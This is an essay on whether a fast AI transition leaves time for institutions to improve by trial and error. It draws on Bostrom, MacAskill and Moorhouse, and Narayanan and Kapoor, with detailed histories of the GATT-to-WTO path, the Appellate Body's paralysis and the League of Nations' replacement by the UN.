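# Trial and error in building international institutions, and whether a fast AI transition leaves time for it

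## Why a fast AI transition might leave no time for trial and error

Many international institutions that govern trade, security and the environment are second or third attempts. The World Trade Organization followed a trade organization that never opened, and the United Nations followed the League of Nations, which failed to prevent the Second World War.

Some researchers who study AI doubt that governments will be able to keep working this way. They expect a fast AI transition, a period in which AI compresses decades of technological change into a few years, and they worry that the rules for such a period would never get a second draft. The reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

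1. Good international institutions usually come from revising ones that failed.
2. Revision takes years, often decades.
3. A fast AI transition would allow less time than that.
4. Some of the errors people could make during the transition are permanent.
5. So coordination on AI, meaning agreement among governments and companies on how to develop and use it, has to work at the first attempt.

Whether institutions improve by failing, and how long that takes, are historical questions with different answers in different cases. The argument that a fast AI transition might leave no time for this also relies on three terms. A revision cycle is the time it takes, after adopting a rule or institution, to see how it works and put a corrected version into force. An unrecoverable failure is one after which the parties can no longer try again. It may have destroyed them, stripped them of power, or left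 them in lock-in, a state in which nobody can in practice change an arrangement, whatever its faults.

### Errors that leave nobody to learn from them

The premise about permanent errors goes back at least to philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. People can eventually recover from an endurable disaster, or at least cope with the damage. Bostrom's examples include a major worldwide recession, a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. A terminal disaster kills its victims or cripples them permanently. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It threatens to end the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to reduce its potential drastically and permanently.

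Bostrom argued that human ways of handling danger grew out of long experience with wars, epidemics, droughts and industrial accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. These disasters left survivors who could change the rules afterwards. An existential disaster would leave no survivors, or none with the power to change anything, so the usual approach ("see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience") cannot work. Governments would have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before anything had gone wrong. Bostrom did not think foresight alone was enough, because people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and it happened anyway.

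He allowed a partial exception in a footnote, which is that people can learn something about a severe disaster from a milder version of it. Small asteroid impacts, for example, help scientists estimate the chance of a large one. He saw no such precedent for most of the serious existential risks.

Bostrom's argument does not depend on speed. Nobody could learn from a danger that ended in extinction, even if it took two centuries to build up. The argument supports the premise about permanent errors but does not establish how much time there is.

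### A century in ten years

The argument that a fast AI transition might leave too little time for trial and error comes from Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). An intelligence explosion is a runaway improvement in AI that begins once AI systems can do AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows roughly 4 percent a year. If the trends last until AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort would then rise sharply, and they think it likely that a hundred years of technological development would fit into less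 than ten. They expect a greater speed-up in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, where experiments are slow.

To show what this would do to institutions, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 packed into the ten years after 1925. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union are all founded in less than eight months, which in reality took nearly seven years. NATO's designers would have had four months to learn from the early United Nations, instead of about three and a half years.

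MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a fast AI transition would speed up technology but not people. If everything in history sped up tenfold, only the dates would change. One version of their thought experiment keeps the century at its normal length but has everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that if his group had had to decide within twenty-four hours, it would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

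Institutions also run on slow timetables. Terms of office last years, and a treaty can take years to negotiate, for reasons that better AI advice might not remove. The last major international agreement on outer space has been effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years.

AI could also shorten the time it takes to revise institutions, which the numbered argument leaves out. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI negotiators that could exchange secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest, and AI advisers that could identify policies worth repealing. But they argue that this help may arrive too late. A group that used moderately capable AI to seize a country would have no reason to ask a later, better AI to restore the balance of power. Some deals also have to be made before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the power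 and resources that exist after superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) to a 20 percent chance of all of it, and so might agree in advance to share. Once one country has won, it has nothing to gain from that deal. If the negotiations failed, both countries could survive but never get another chance to agree.

### Too few attempts, or one fatal one

One worry about a fast AI transition is that it will leave time for too few attempts, and another is that a failed attempt could be final. People often conflate the two, but either can be true without the other.

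Suppose governments agree on who pays when an AI agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf) causes harm, but the rule works badly and takes eight years to correct. If the transition lasts five years, the bad rule covers all of it. Victims go without compensation and some useful products never appear. The governments get only one attempt during the transition, and the harm is serious, but they later amend the rule and recover.

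The first atomic test, in 1945, illustrates the reverse case. Bostrom recalls that there was some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The fear was groundless, but had it been right, no amount of time afterwards would have been enough to correct the mistake. The nuclear arsenals that followed are a longer example. Washington and Moscow had decades to revise their agreements, but an all-out war at any point might have prevented further revision.

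A well-meant institution can itself be a mistake that cannot be undone. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could make treaties binding, for instance through automated enforcers that neither side can dismiss. That would help states trust each other's promises, which they now find hard to do, but it would also let two governments bind themselves indefinitely to terms that both came to regret. Automated armies and bureaucracies could similarly entrench a ruler inside a country, because a ruler who no longer needs human supporters need not fear that they will change their minds.

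If the problem is too few attempts, faster revision helps. This is the purpose of adaptive governance, the general name for rules and institutions designed to change as evidence comes in. Experimentalist governance is one form of it, in which the parties agree on broad goals, let each other choose how to pursue them, report their results, review each other's work, and regularly revise the goals and methods, much as the members of the ozone treaties do. If the problem is a failure that would rule out further attempts, faster revision helps only before it happens, while there are still near misses to learn from. Speed also makes that learning harder, because on the compressed calendar more than one nuclear close call happens every year on average, and the people in charge would have to learn from each one before the next.

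### Wildavsky's defence of error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked what he called trial without error, the demand that nobody introduce a technology until its developers have solved the problems it will create. Taken literally, the demand would rule out every new technology, because nobody knows beforehand how one will turn out. In practice it makes new technologies more expensive and so rarer. People then make fewer mistakes, but they also learn less and go on living with old dangers that some untried method might have removed. Wildavsky thought that resilience, by which he meant learning from error how to bounce back in better shape, usually protects people better than prevention does.

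This counts against treating the first-attempt argument as a reason to wait for a perfect treaty. While negotiators wait, the existing arrangements stay in force with all their faults, and nobody learns which parts of a new treaty would have worked.

But Wildavsky allowed the exception that Bostrom later built on. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years before the book, in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Sanford Weiner described a society that sees its surroundings as so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the system and cause catastrophe. They wrote that people in that situation would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from, instead of reacting to the ones they could overcome. The passage is about how dangerous things look, which may differ from how dangerous they are, but it makes the same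 distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable harm.

Whether anticipation can work remains in dispute. Martin Katzman, who reviewed *Searching for Safety* for the *Cato Journal*, thought that good risk management needs both anticipation and a general capacity to respond. In his view, anticipation works well for familiar technologies whose accidents are not catastrophic, but it is difficult or impossible for unfamiliar ones, where a general capacity to respond may be more useful. Advanced AI is unfamiliar and, if Bostrom is right, possibly catastrophic, so governments would most need foresight where they are worst at it. This leaves intact the premise that some errors would be permanent, but gives little reason to think that anyone can supply the foresight the conclusion demands. Running small trials early, while mistakes still do little harm, would partly address the problem.

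### Does AI spread slowly enough for ordinary correction?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that the AI transition will be fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing an AI method from using it. They argue that the method must be turned into products, people must adopt them, and organizations must restructure around them, and that each stage has a speed limit. Electric power barely raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades of cautious testing. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working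 hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that institutions will have time to adjust in the usual way, because most harm comes from using AI rather than inventing it. Their example is the 2010 stock market "flash crash", in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. This was a complete cycle of failure and revision, and it began with a failure that markets could survive.

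Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They grant that safety regulation would be harder if AI were adopted too quickly for regulators to step in in time, though in 2025 they had seen no example of this in a consequential task. In a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they add that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. Even then, they expect obstacles outside the technology to hold it back. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, starting with the claim that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse.

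Economic evidence from 2026 supported Narayanan and Kapoor. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) cites the writer Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety but found average GDP growth, unemployment below five percent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But these figures measure the labour market, and they would look much the same even if an army, a criminal group or an AI laboratory were moving fast.

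Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. They also estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the most advanced, so a government that restricts a dangerous capability gains only a few months to prepare. Because slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, they rely on resilience instead. When computer worms first spread across the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and defenders recovered through better patching, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws. Trial and error worked there because the damage was bearable, but the damage from a biological attack might not be. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical know-how, and that governments can tighten controls on these now, for instance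 by screening orders for synthetic biology.

One of the speed limits may also be loosening. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues examined Google's report that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticized Google for withholding the code and the prompt, but still counted it as further evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. A firm that can hand a whole task to agents has fewer people to retrain and reorganize around the new tool.

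Even where AI spreads slowly, the extra time helps only if governments use it to correct their rules. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the weakness of American policymaking on veto points and procedures that have accumulated over decades. As of May 2026, they had not yet seen concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, all of which their opponents also support. If governments stall on measures that both camps accept, their rules could fall behind even a technology that takes decades to spread.

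## From the failed International Trade Organization to the WTO

The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened on 1 January 1995. Its members use it to negotiate rules on tariffs, subsidies and other barriers to trade, and to settle disputes about those rules. Governments had drawn up a charter for a similar body, the International Trade Organization, in 1948, but that attempt had failed by 1950. For the 45 years in between, a temporary agreement that nobody had meant to keep governed much of world trade. Most of the learning that led to the WTO happened under that agreement, rather than through the failure of the first attempt, and a fast AI transition might leave no time for this kind of learning.

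### A stopgap that outlasted the plan

After the Second World War, the United States and Britain wanted to prevent a return to the protectionism of the 1930s. More than fifty countries joined negotiations to create the International Trade Organization. According to the WTO's *The GATT years*, the organization's ambitious draft charter covered employment, commodity agreements, restrictive business practices, international investment and services as well as trade.

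A charter that broad would take years, so in December 1945 fifteen countries began separate talks on cutting tariffs. Roy Santana, a WTO official, describes the plan in *More GATT Negotiating History*. Countries could have undermined the tariff cuts by other means, such as quotas, so the deal also needed some general rules. To save time, the negotiators copied these from the charter drafts and adjusted them slightly. The result was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Twenty-three countries signed its final act on 30 October 1947, together with 45,000 tariff concessions that covered about a fifth of world trade. They expected the new organization, once it existed, to absorb the agreement.

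Most of these governments would have needed their parliaments' approval to bring the GATT fully into force. They avoided the delay with a Protocol of Provisional Application, which took effect on 1 January 1948. It required them to apply the main trade rules only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation", so a government could join without changing its laws. Six countries signed the protocol on the first day, including the United States and Britain. Santana argues that these six signatures, rather than the 23 on the final act, gave the trading system its legal basis.

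Negotiators finished the ITO charter in Havana in March 1948, but the US Senate never ratified it. American protectionists disliked its commitment to lower trade barriers, while many business groups that favoured free trade thought it left governments too much room to plan their economies and restrict trade. In 1950 the US government announced that it would stop asking Congress for approval, and other countries saw little point in an organization without the world's largest economy. The GATT may have made the charter easier to abandon, because it had already brought in the tariff cuts that exporters wanted.

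The GATT continued under an "interim" secretariat that governments had set up for the International Trade Organization, which never opened. According to McRae's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2021), nobody tried to make the arrangement permanent until the negotiations that created the WTO.

### Eight rounds of bargaining

Governments developed the GATT through negotiating rounds. The WTO counts eight, including the original talks of 1947.

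| Round | Years | Countries | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | Tariffs |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | Tariffs |
| Torquay | 1951 | 38 | Tariffs |
| Geneva | 1956 | 26 | Tariffs |
| Dillon | 1960–61 | 26 | Tariffs |
| Kennedy | 1964–67 | 62 | Tariffs, anti-dumping |
| Tokyo | 1973–79 | 102 | Tariffs, other trade barriers |
| Uruguay | 1986–94 | 123 | All of these, plus services, intellectual property, agriculture, dispute settlement and the WTO itself |

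In the early rounds, each country asked its main trading partners for tariff cuts and offered cuts in return. Under the GATT's most-favoured-nation rule, a country that lowered a tariff for one member had to lower it for all of them. This let a few large traders do most of the bargaining, and the United States, the European countries and Japan dominated the rounds. A government could also suspend a concession if it caused a surge of imports that seriously injured a domestic industry.

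The Tokyo Round went furthest in testing rules on a small scale. It produced nine agreements on subjects such as subsidies, technical standards and government procurement. People called them codes because they bound only the countries that signed them, most of which were industrialized. In the Uruguay Round, negotiators amended several codes and made them binding on every member.

Anti-dumping rules went through more versions than most trade rules. A company dumps a product when it sells it abroad for less than at home, and the original GATT contained a short article on what importing countries could do about it. Governments agreed on a fuller code in 1967, replaced it 12 years later in 1979, and replaced that 16 years later, in 1995, with rules for all WTO members.

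By the 1980s the GATT was becoming less effective. Tariffs on industrial goods in the nine largest industrial markets were falling toward an average of 4.7 percent, but in the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s governments protected their industries by other means, including subsidies and private deals to divide up markets. The GATT also did not cover the growing trade in services. These problems led governments to start the Uruguay Round of negotiations, which took seven and a half years.

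### How the losing side lost its veto

The GATT's founders wrote very little about disputes. A country could complain that another member's conduct had deprived it of a benefit it expected from the agreement, even if that conduct broke no rule. The members would then jointly investigate, make recommendations and, in serious cases, allow the complainant to retaliate by withdrawing its own concessions. McRae points out that the text set out no procedure for any of this.

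GATT members developed their procedure for settling disputes as they went along. In 1948 the chair of the meeting gave a ruling. From 1949 members used working parties, which included the countries in dispute and looked for a settlement both could accept. From 1952 they turned to panels, usually of three people, which took written submissions, held hearings and reported on who was right. Countries largely stopped bringing cases in the 1960s and returned to the procedure in the 1970s. The WTO (2018) calls this history "pragmatic experimentation", which is fair because hardly any of it required a change to the treaty.

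Throughout this period, the rules had a fault that let the losing country block a panel's report. A report had no legal effect until the members, including the loser, adopted it by consensus, which meant that no member present objected. A country facing a complaint could also stop it at the start, because setting up a panel required consensus too.

The veto did less damage than one might expect. Rubini (2021) calls it a "miracle" that the system worked reasonably well for more than 45 years, and reports that members adopted 80 percent of panel reports. They probably did so because every large trader expected to win some cases and lose others, and wanted its own wins to count. But the 80 percent figure probably overstates how well the system worked, since it leaves out complaints that countries never brought because they expected a veto. According to the Cato Institute (2020), losing governments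 also blocked reports more often towards the end of the GATT era.

Trade lawyers proposed limits on the veto while the GATT was still in force. In 1989, halfway through the Uruguay Round, governments agreed on a trial basis that a complainant should normally get its panel, but they kept the veto over the final report. The WTO agreements removed that veto by reversing the consensus rule, so members now adopt a panel report unless there is a consensus to reject it. The winning country would have to join that consensus, so in practice reports are always adopted.

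Because a government could no longer veto a bad ruling, the designers added the Appellate Body as a safeguard. It was a standing group of seven judges, three of whom would hear each appeal on points of law. Members brought 324 complaints in the new system's first ten years, more than in nearly five decades of the GATT.

Governments took 47 years, from 1948 to 1995, to remove the veto. The slow part was getting all of them to give up this protection, including those that expected to lose cases.

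### The veto returns

The WTO's designers let rulings take effect unless members rejected them by consensus, so a single member could no longer block one. They still required consensus to appoint appeal judges, which allowed any member to block every appointment.

By February 2018 the Trump administration was blocking every new appointment to the WTO's Appellate Body. AFP's *WTO chief urges US to avoid paralysing trade system* (2018) reported US officials' complaint that rulings unfairly favoured developing nations such as China. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges expired. The remaining judge could not hear appeals alone, so the Appellate Body stopped working.

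Later administrations continued the block. At a meeting on 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies, as the group had done 101 times before, and the United States again refused. It mainly argues that the judges created rights and obligations members had never agreed to. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

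At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel to examine American duties of 25 percent and 12.5 percent on its goods. The United States objected, which a country can do only once. If Brazil asks again, the panel will go ahead. But if Brazil then wins, the United States can appeal to an Appellate Body that has no judges, which trade lawyers call an appeal into the void. Members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so the losing side can again veto a report, although no one voted to restore that power. The essay *Multilateralism's Fragmentation* criticizes the United States for using a gap it created to avoid complying with a report.

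In 2020 the European Union, China and other members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. They agreed in advance to send appeals in disputes with each other to arbitrators. The WTO's dispute rules already allowed arbitration between willing parties, so the group did not need anyone else's consent. The arrangement gives its participants a way to appeal, but the United States has not joined, so it could not help Brazil in this case.

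### Why revision slowed after 1995

Under the GATT, a failed negotiation did little harm, because the old tariffs stayed in force and governments could try again in a few years. The agreement was provisional and had modest legal force. Members authorized retaliation only once in its history, and the country given permission never used it. Three or four large economies could settle most of a deal among themselves, and each had some reason to keep its commitments because they expected to meet again in the next round.

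The number of WTO members, 166 by 2026, and the veto each one has explain only part of what went wrong afterwards, though they are commonly given as the reason. The GATT also worked by consensus in practice, and 123 countries took part in the Uruguay Round.

Governments also had more to fear from a new rule once a court could enforce it. The loser could ignore a GATT panel report on a vague promise, but under the WTO the same promise might lead to a binding ruling and retaliation. Governments were naturally cautious about agreeing to new rules, which left the judges to fill gaps that the negotiators had not. Members began reviewing the dispute rules in 1997 and had changed nothing by the time the system was ten years old. If the United States was right that the judges had overreached, members had no working procedure for correcting them, which left blocking appointments as a crude alternative.

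The single package was another obstacle. In the Uruguay Round, a country had to accept nearly everything or stay out. That worked partly because a country that stayed out could not rely on the old agreement for long. The protocol that had kept the GATT provisionally in force since 1948 ended a year after the WTO opened.

Members faced no comparable pressure in the next round, because any member that rejected the deal would keep all the rights won in 1995. They launched the round in Doha in 2001, again as a single package, and planned to finish by the start of 2005. The talks broke down in 2008, largely over how far developing countries could raise tariffs to protect their farmers from a surge in imports. In 2015 ministers recorded that they no longer agreed on whether to continue.

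Smaller deals sometimes worked better. In 1997 members concluded separate agreements on telecommunications, information technology equipment and financial services, though similar talks on shipping had failed. But the 1970s method of writing codes that only some members sign has become harder to use, because adding such an agreement to the WTO's rules requires the consent of all members. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reported that in October 2026 opponents were still blocking an agreement on electronic commerce with 67 participants.

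### Reform after the Yaoundé conference

All WTO members have treated reform of the organization as a priority since June 2022. They also promised then to have a fully working dispute system by the end of 2024, but missed that deadline. In Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe found that positions were converging on only one subject, easier access to dispute settlement for developing countries, and that no movement had been reported even on that since December 2024.

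Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. According to the Centre for European Reform, members had hoped for little more than an orderly process for discussing reform. They failed to get it because of a dispute over e-commerce. The United States wanted a permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloads, while Brazil wanted only four more years. The broadcaster DW reported that Brazil was objecting in protest over a separate argument about agriculture. When the e-commerce deal failed, so did the joint declaration. Linking subjects had helped earlier rounds, because a country could accept a loss on one in return for a gain on another. In Yaoundé, it allowed a dispute about agriculture to hold up a plan for discussing reform.

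The ministers sent the draft reform plan back to their ambassadors in Geneva. According to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026), Cameroon later pointed out that most ministers had left each of the last four conferences after about two days, before the decisions began. In a statement after the conference, the Office of the US Trade Representative argued that any future the WTO has as a place to negotiate lies in agreements among only some of its members. That would be a return to something like the Tokyo Round codes.

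Since June, four ambassadors have led separate talks on decision-making, basic principles, development and fair competition. By October, several small delegations complained that they could not keep up with the meetings, while others wanted to stop discussing procedure and start on substance. On 30 November the Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told members that substantive negotiations had not yet resumed in any area, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The chair of the talks on fishing subsidies was more hopeful and planned to start work on a text early in 2027. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028, more than eight years after the Appellate Body stopped functioning.

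### Learning or luck?

Governments signed the GATT five months before they finished the ITO charter and three years before Washington gave the charter up, so they could not have designed the GATT using lessons from the charter's failure. They took most of its text from the charter's drafts. The GATT was a fallback, and it survived because it was already in operation when the charter failed.

The case for learning is much stronger for the years after 1948. In *The Creation of the Multilateral Trade Court* (2015), Manfred Elsig and Jappe Eckhardt explain the 1995 dispute system as a result of "experiential learning". Negotiators designing an institution cannot be sure who will gain from it, so they look for clues, and decades of panel reports would have given them many. The WTO kept the panel procedure that members had worked out under the GATT and changed the part that had caused trouble.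 The move from voluntary codes to general rules followed the same pattern.

So governments did learn by trial and error, but they learned mainly from the GATT, which worked imperfectly for decades, and hardly at all from the failed ITO. They still made new mistakes. When they created the WTO, they removed each government's veto over rulings but overlooked its veto over the appointment of appeals judges, and the use of that veto disabled the appeals system 24 years later.

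Better analysis, by AI or by anyone else, could shorten some of this process. It might have spotted the appointments problem in the draft. It would have helped less with the decades in which governments knew about the old veto and kept it, or with the seven years since 2019, in which 132 governments have agreed on the remedy and one has refused. Governments could tolerate the delay because countries kept trading throughout. Later designers can more quickly copy what happened by luck in 1947 and put a modest temporary agreement into force before the ambitious one can fail.

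## From the League of Nations to the United Nations

Governments improved the GATT while it was in force, but they replaced the League of Nations only after the Second World War had destroyed it. The League opened in January 1920, and the United Nations (UN) Charter took effect almost 26 years later, in October 1945. The Charter's designers had studied the League's failures closely, but they could act on what they learned only because of a war that killed tens of millions of people.

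### How the League was supposed to stop wars

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, restricted war but did not ban it. Members had to take any serious dispute to arbitration, to a court or to the League's Council, and then wait three months after the result before fighting. If every Council member not involved in the dispute agreed on a report, no League member could go to war with a country that complied with it. If they disagreed, members could do whatever they thought right. In Article 10, members also promised to protect each other's territory against aggression, but the Council could only "advise" them how.

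Under Article 16, if a country went to war in breach of these duties, the other members had to treat this as an act of war against all of them and immediately cut off trade and finance with it. The Council could only recommend what armed forces each member should contribute.

Members weakened the Covenant's article on sanctions in 1921, before they had ever used it. *Economic Sanctions and International Security* describes nineteen resolutions that interpreted and qualified the article, one of which left each member to decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. The Assembly, in which every member had a seat, also proposed an amendment letting the Council postpone sanctions for countries that would lose heavily from them. According to the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, that amendment had still not been ratified when the League closed.

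Most decisions in the League of Nations needed the agreement of every member at the meeting, which gave each one a veto. The lawyer Robert James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, counts up to 15 such vetoes in the Council and 58 in the Assembly.

The United States never joined the League, although President Woodrow Wilson had proposed it. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge warned that Article 10 would take away Congress's power to declare war. Many Republican senators would have accepted the treaty with reservations, but Wilson refused to compromise, and the treaty fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The absence of the United States weakened sanctions in particular, because a country cut off by the League could still trade with the world's largest economy.

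### Manchuria and Ethiopia

Japan began seizing Manchuria, in north-eastern China, on 18 September 1931. China appealed to the League, and Japan used its vote to block a resolution condemning the invasion. The dispute later went to the Assembly under an article that excluded the parties' votes. On 24 February 1933, seventeen months after the invasion began, the Assembly found against Japan, with only Japan voting against. Members agreed not to recognize the state that Japan had set up in Manchuria, but they imposed no sanctions. A month later Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

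The League moved much faster over Ethiopia. Italy invaded in early October 1935, and on 7 October the members of the Council found that Italy had broken the Covenant. Sanctions followed, but they left out oil, and the League called for no military action. The United States, as a neutral, cut off military supplies to both the attacker and the victim. Italy occupied Ethiopia anyway, and the League lifted the sanctions on 15 July 1936.

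Engelsberg Ideas' *Dumbarton Oaks* attributes the League's weakness to the Council veto, the territorial guarantees and the inaction of the most powerful members. The Manchuria and Ethiopia crises suggest that inaction mattered most. Japan's veto caused delay, but the League got around it and still did very little. No veto stopped the League from acting against Italy. Both times the members had the votes to act but were unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to stop a large power.

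The League was firmer with the Soviet Union, which it expelled on 14 December 1939, two weeks after the Soviet attack on Finland. James writes that Stalin resented the expulsion and brought it up later when he insisted on a broad veto at the UN.

### What the Charter changed

Officials from the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China drafted proposals for the United Nations in autumn 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington. About fifty countries then debated and amended them in San Francisco from April to June 1945. Dorn (2008) compared the two treaties in *The League Covenant and the UN Charter* and concluded that the Charter preserved and expanded the Covenant's basic provisions. The main differences concern power and obligation.

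| Question | League Covenant | UN Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Council or the Assembly | The Security Council; the General Assembly can discuss and recommend |
| Who can block a decision? | Any member present, except on procedure; in some disputes the parties' votes do not count | Any of five permanent members, except on procedure; a party to a dispute must abstain on peaceful settlement |
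| Who must act? | Every member, once it judges for itself that there has been a breach | Every member, once the Security Council decides on enforcement |
| How does force begin? | The Council recommends what forces members should send | The Security Council can order military action, using forces that members pledge in advance |
| Can a member leave? | Yes, with two years' notice | The Charter has no withdrawal clause |

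Several of these changes responded to specific failures of the League. Under the Covenant, each government could decide that no breach had occurred and go on trading, so the Charter made the Security Council's enforcement decisions binding. The League had no troops to call on, so the Charter called for agreements in which members would pledge troops. The Security Council can also order provisional measures, such as a ceasefire, before it decides on a full response. The British government wrote in *A Commentary on the Charter of the United Nations* (1945) that the League's experience had shown how necessary such measures could be.

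Japan, Germany and Italy had left the League by giving notice. According to the international lawyer Nigel White (2019), the drafters of the UN Charter omitted a withdrawal clause because leaving the League had been so easy. They also dropped the guarantee of every member's territory, which had caused Wilson so much trouble in the Senate. UN members instead promise not to use force against one another's territory.

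Other changes were meant to keep the United States in the new organization. The Covenant had been part of the peace treaties, so senators who disliked the peace terms could vote against both. The Charter was a separate treaty. President Franklin Roosevelt appointed leading Republicans to the American delegation. The planners scheduled the conference before the war ended because they feared governments would lose interest afterwards. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

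### Why the great powers kept a veto

James argues that the leaders of all four powers wanted a veto and disagreed only about whether a country could use it in a dispute of its own. This contradicts a common account, in which Stalin forced the veto on the others. An American plan of December 1943 would have made the parties to a dispute abstain. The Soviet Union, which expected to be outnumbered in the Security Council, refused, and the Dumbarton Oaks proposals left the voting rules open. By January 1945 Roosevelt was worried that the United States might have a dispute with Mexico and no vote on it. At Yalta in February, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed that a party would have to abstain only on proposals for peaceful settlement, so a permanent member could veto sanctions or force against itself.

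The Americans compared this rule with the League's. The US State Department's *Minutes of the Fifty-Fifth Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* (1945) record a discussion in San Francisco on 26 May. Leo Pasvolsky, the official who had led the drafting, described three possible systems: unanimity as in the League, majority voting, and a qualified majority that protected the great powers. He thought majority voting was politically impossible, and that unanimity would "stymie" the organization.

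Smaller countries objected that the veto contradicted the equality of states. Herbert Evatt of Australia accepted a veto over military action for the powers that would do the fighting, but not a veto over discussion. On 1 June the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, demanded a veto over discussion too. Stalin overruled him five days later, which may have saved the conference. Senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft in front of the delegates to show them what defeating the veto over action would mean. On 20 June the committee approved that veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

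The designers knew that they were creating a new kind of deadlock. In its commentary, the British government acknowledged that the UN could not take enforcement action against a great power without a major war, and that if such a case arose, the UN would have failed in its purpose. The designers preferred an organization that could not act against its strongest members to one that those members would refuse to join or would leave. This was a reasonable lesson to draw from the absence of the United States from the League, but it did not solve the problem of Manchuria and Ethiopia, where the aggressors, Japan and Italy, were permanent members of the League's Council. If the Charter's voting rules had applied in 1935, Italy could have vetoed the sanctions against it.

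### How the UN has changed since 1945

In his closing speech at San Francisco, President Harry Truman predicted that the Charter would be "expanded and improved as time goes on". It has proved hard to amend. Two-thirds of the members must ratify a change, including all five permanent members of the Security Council: the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia, which took over the Soviet seat.

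Amendments to the UN Charter came into force in 1965, 1968 and 1973. The first enlarged the Security Council from 11 members to 15 and adjusted its voting rules to match. It also enlarged the Economic and Social Council, which the 1973 amendment enlarged again. Each came into force between one and a half and two and a half years after it was adopted, so the procedure can work fairly quickly when the permanent members agree. None of the amendments reduced the permanent members' power.

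The 1968 amendment concerned Article 109, which provides for a general conference to review the whole Charter. The drafters expected governments to consider holding one after ten years. In 1955 the General Assembly agreed in principle that a conference should take place at a suitable time, but none has been held. Any changes a conference proposed would still need ratification by every permanent member, so each would keep its veto over amendments.

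The UN has changed more through practice than through amendments to its Charter. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, and in 1946 some commentators assumed that an absence or abstention would block a resolution. Governments came to treat only a vote against a resolution as a veto. This mattered in 1950, when the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council because the government in Taiwan still held China's seat. The Council approved resolutions on the Korean War in June and July without the Soviet delegates, who returned in August and began using the veto again.

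In November 1950 the General Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution, sponsored by the United States. The resolution lets the Assembly recommend collective measures, including the use of force, when a veto prevents the Security Council from acting. This got around the veto by returning to something like the League's system, since each government decides for itself whether to follow the Assembly's recommendation.

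Peacekeeping also developed without a Charter amendment. Members never signed the agreements that were supposed to give the Security Council its own forces. Instead, the UN began sending observers and lightly armed troops to supervise ceasefires, usually with the consent of the countries involved. The first armed force went to Egypt in November 1956, after Israel, Britain and France had attacked it. Britain and France vetoed action in the Security Council, so the General Assembly used the Uniting for Peace procedure and created the force within days. Governments could change the UN quickly when the new arrangement was voluntary and none of them had to give up a legal power.

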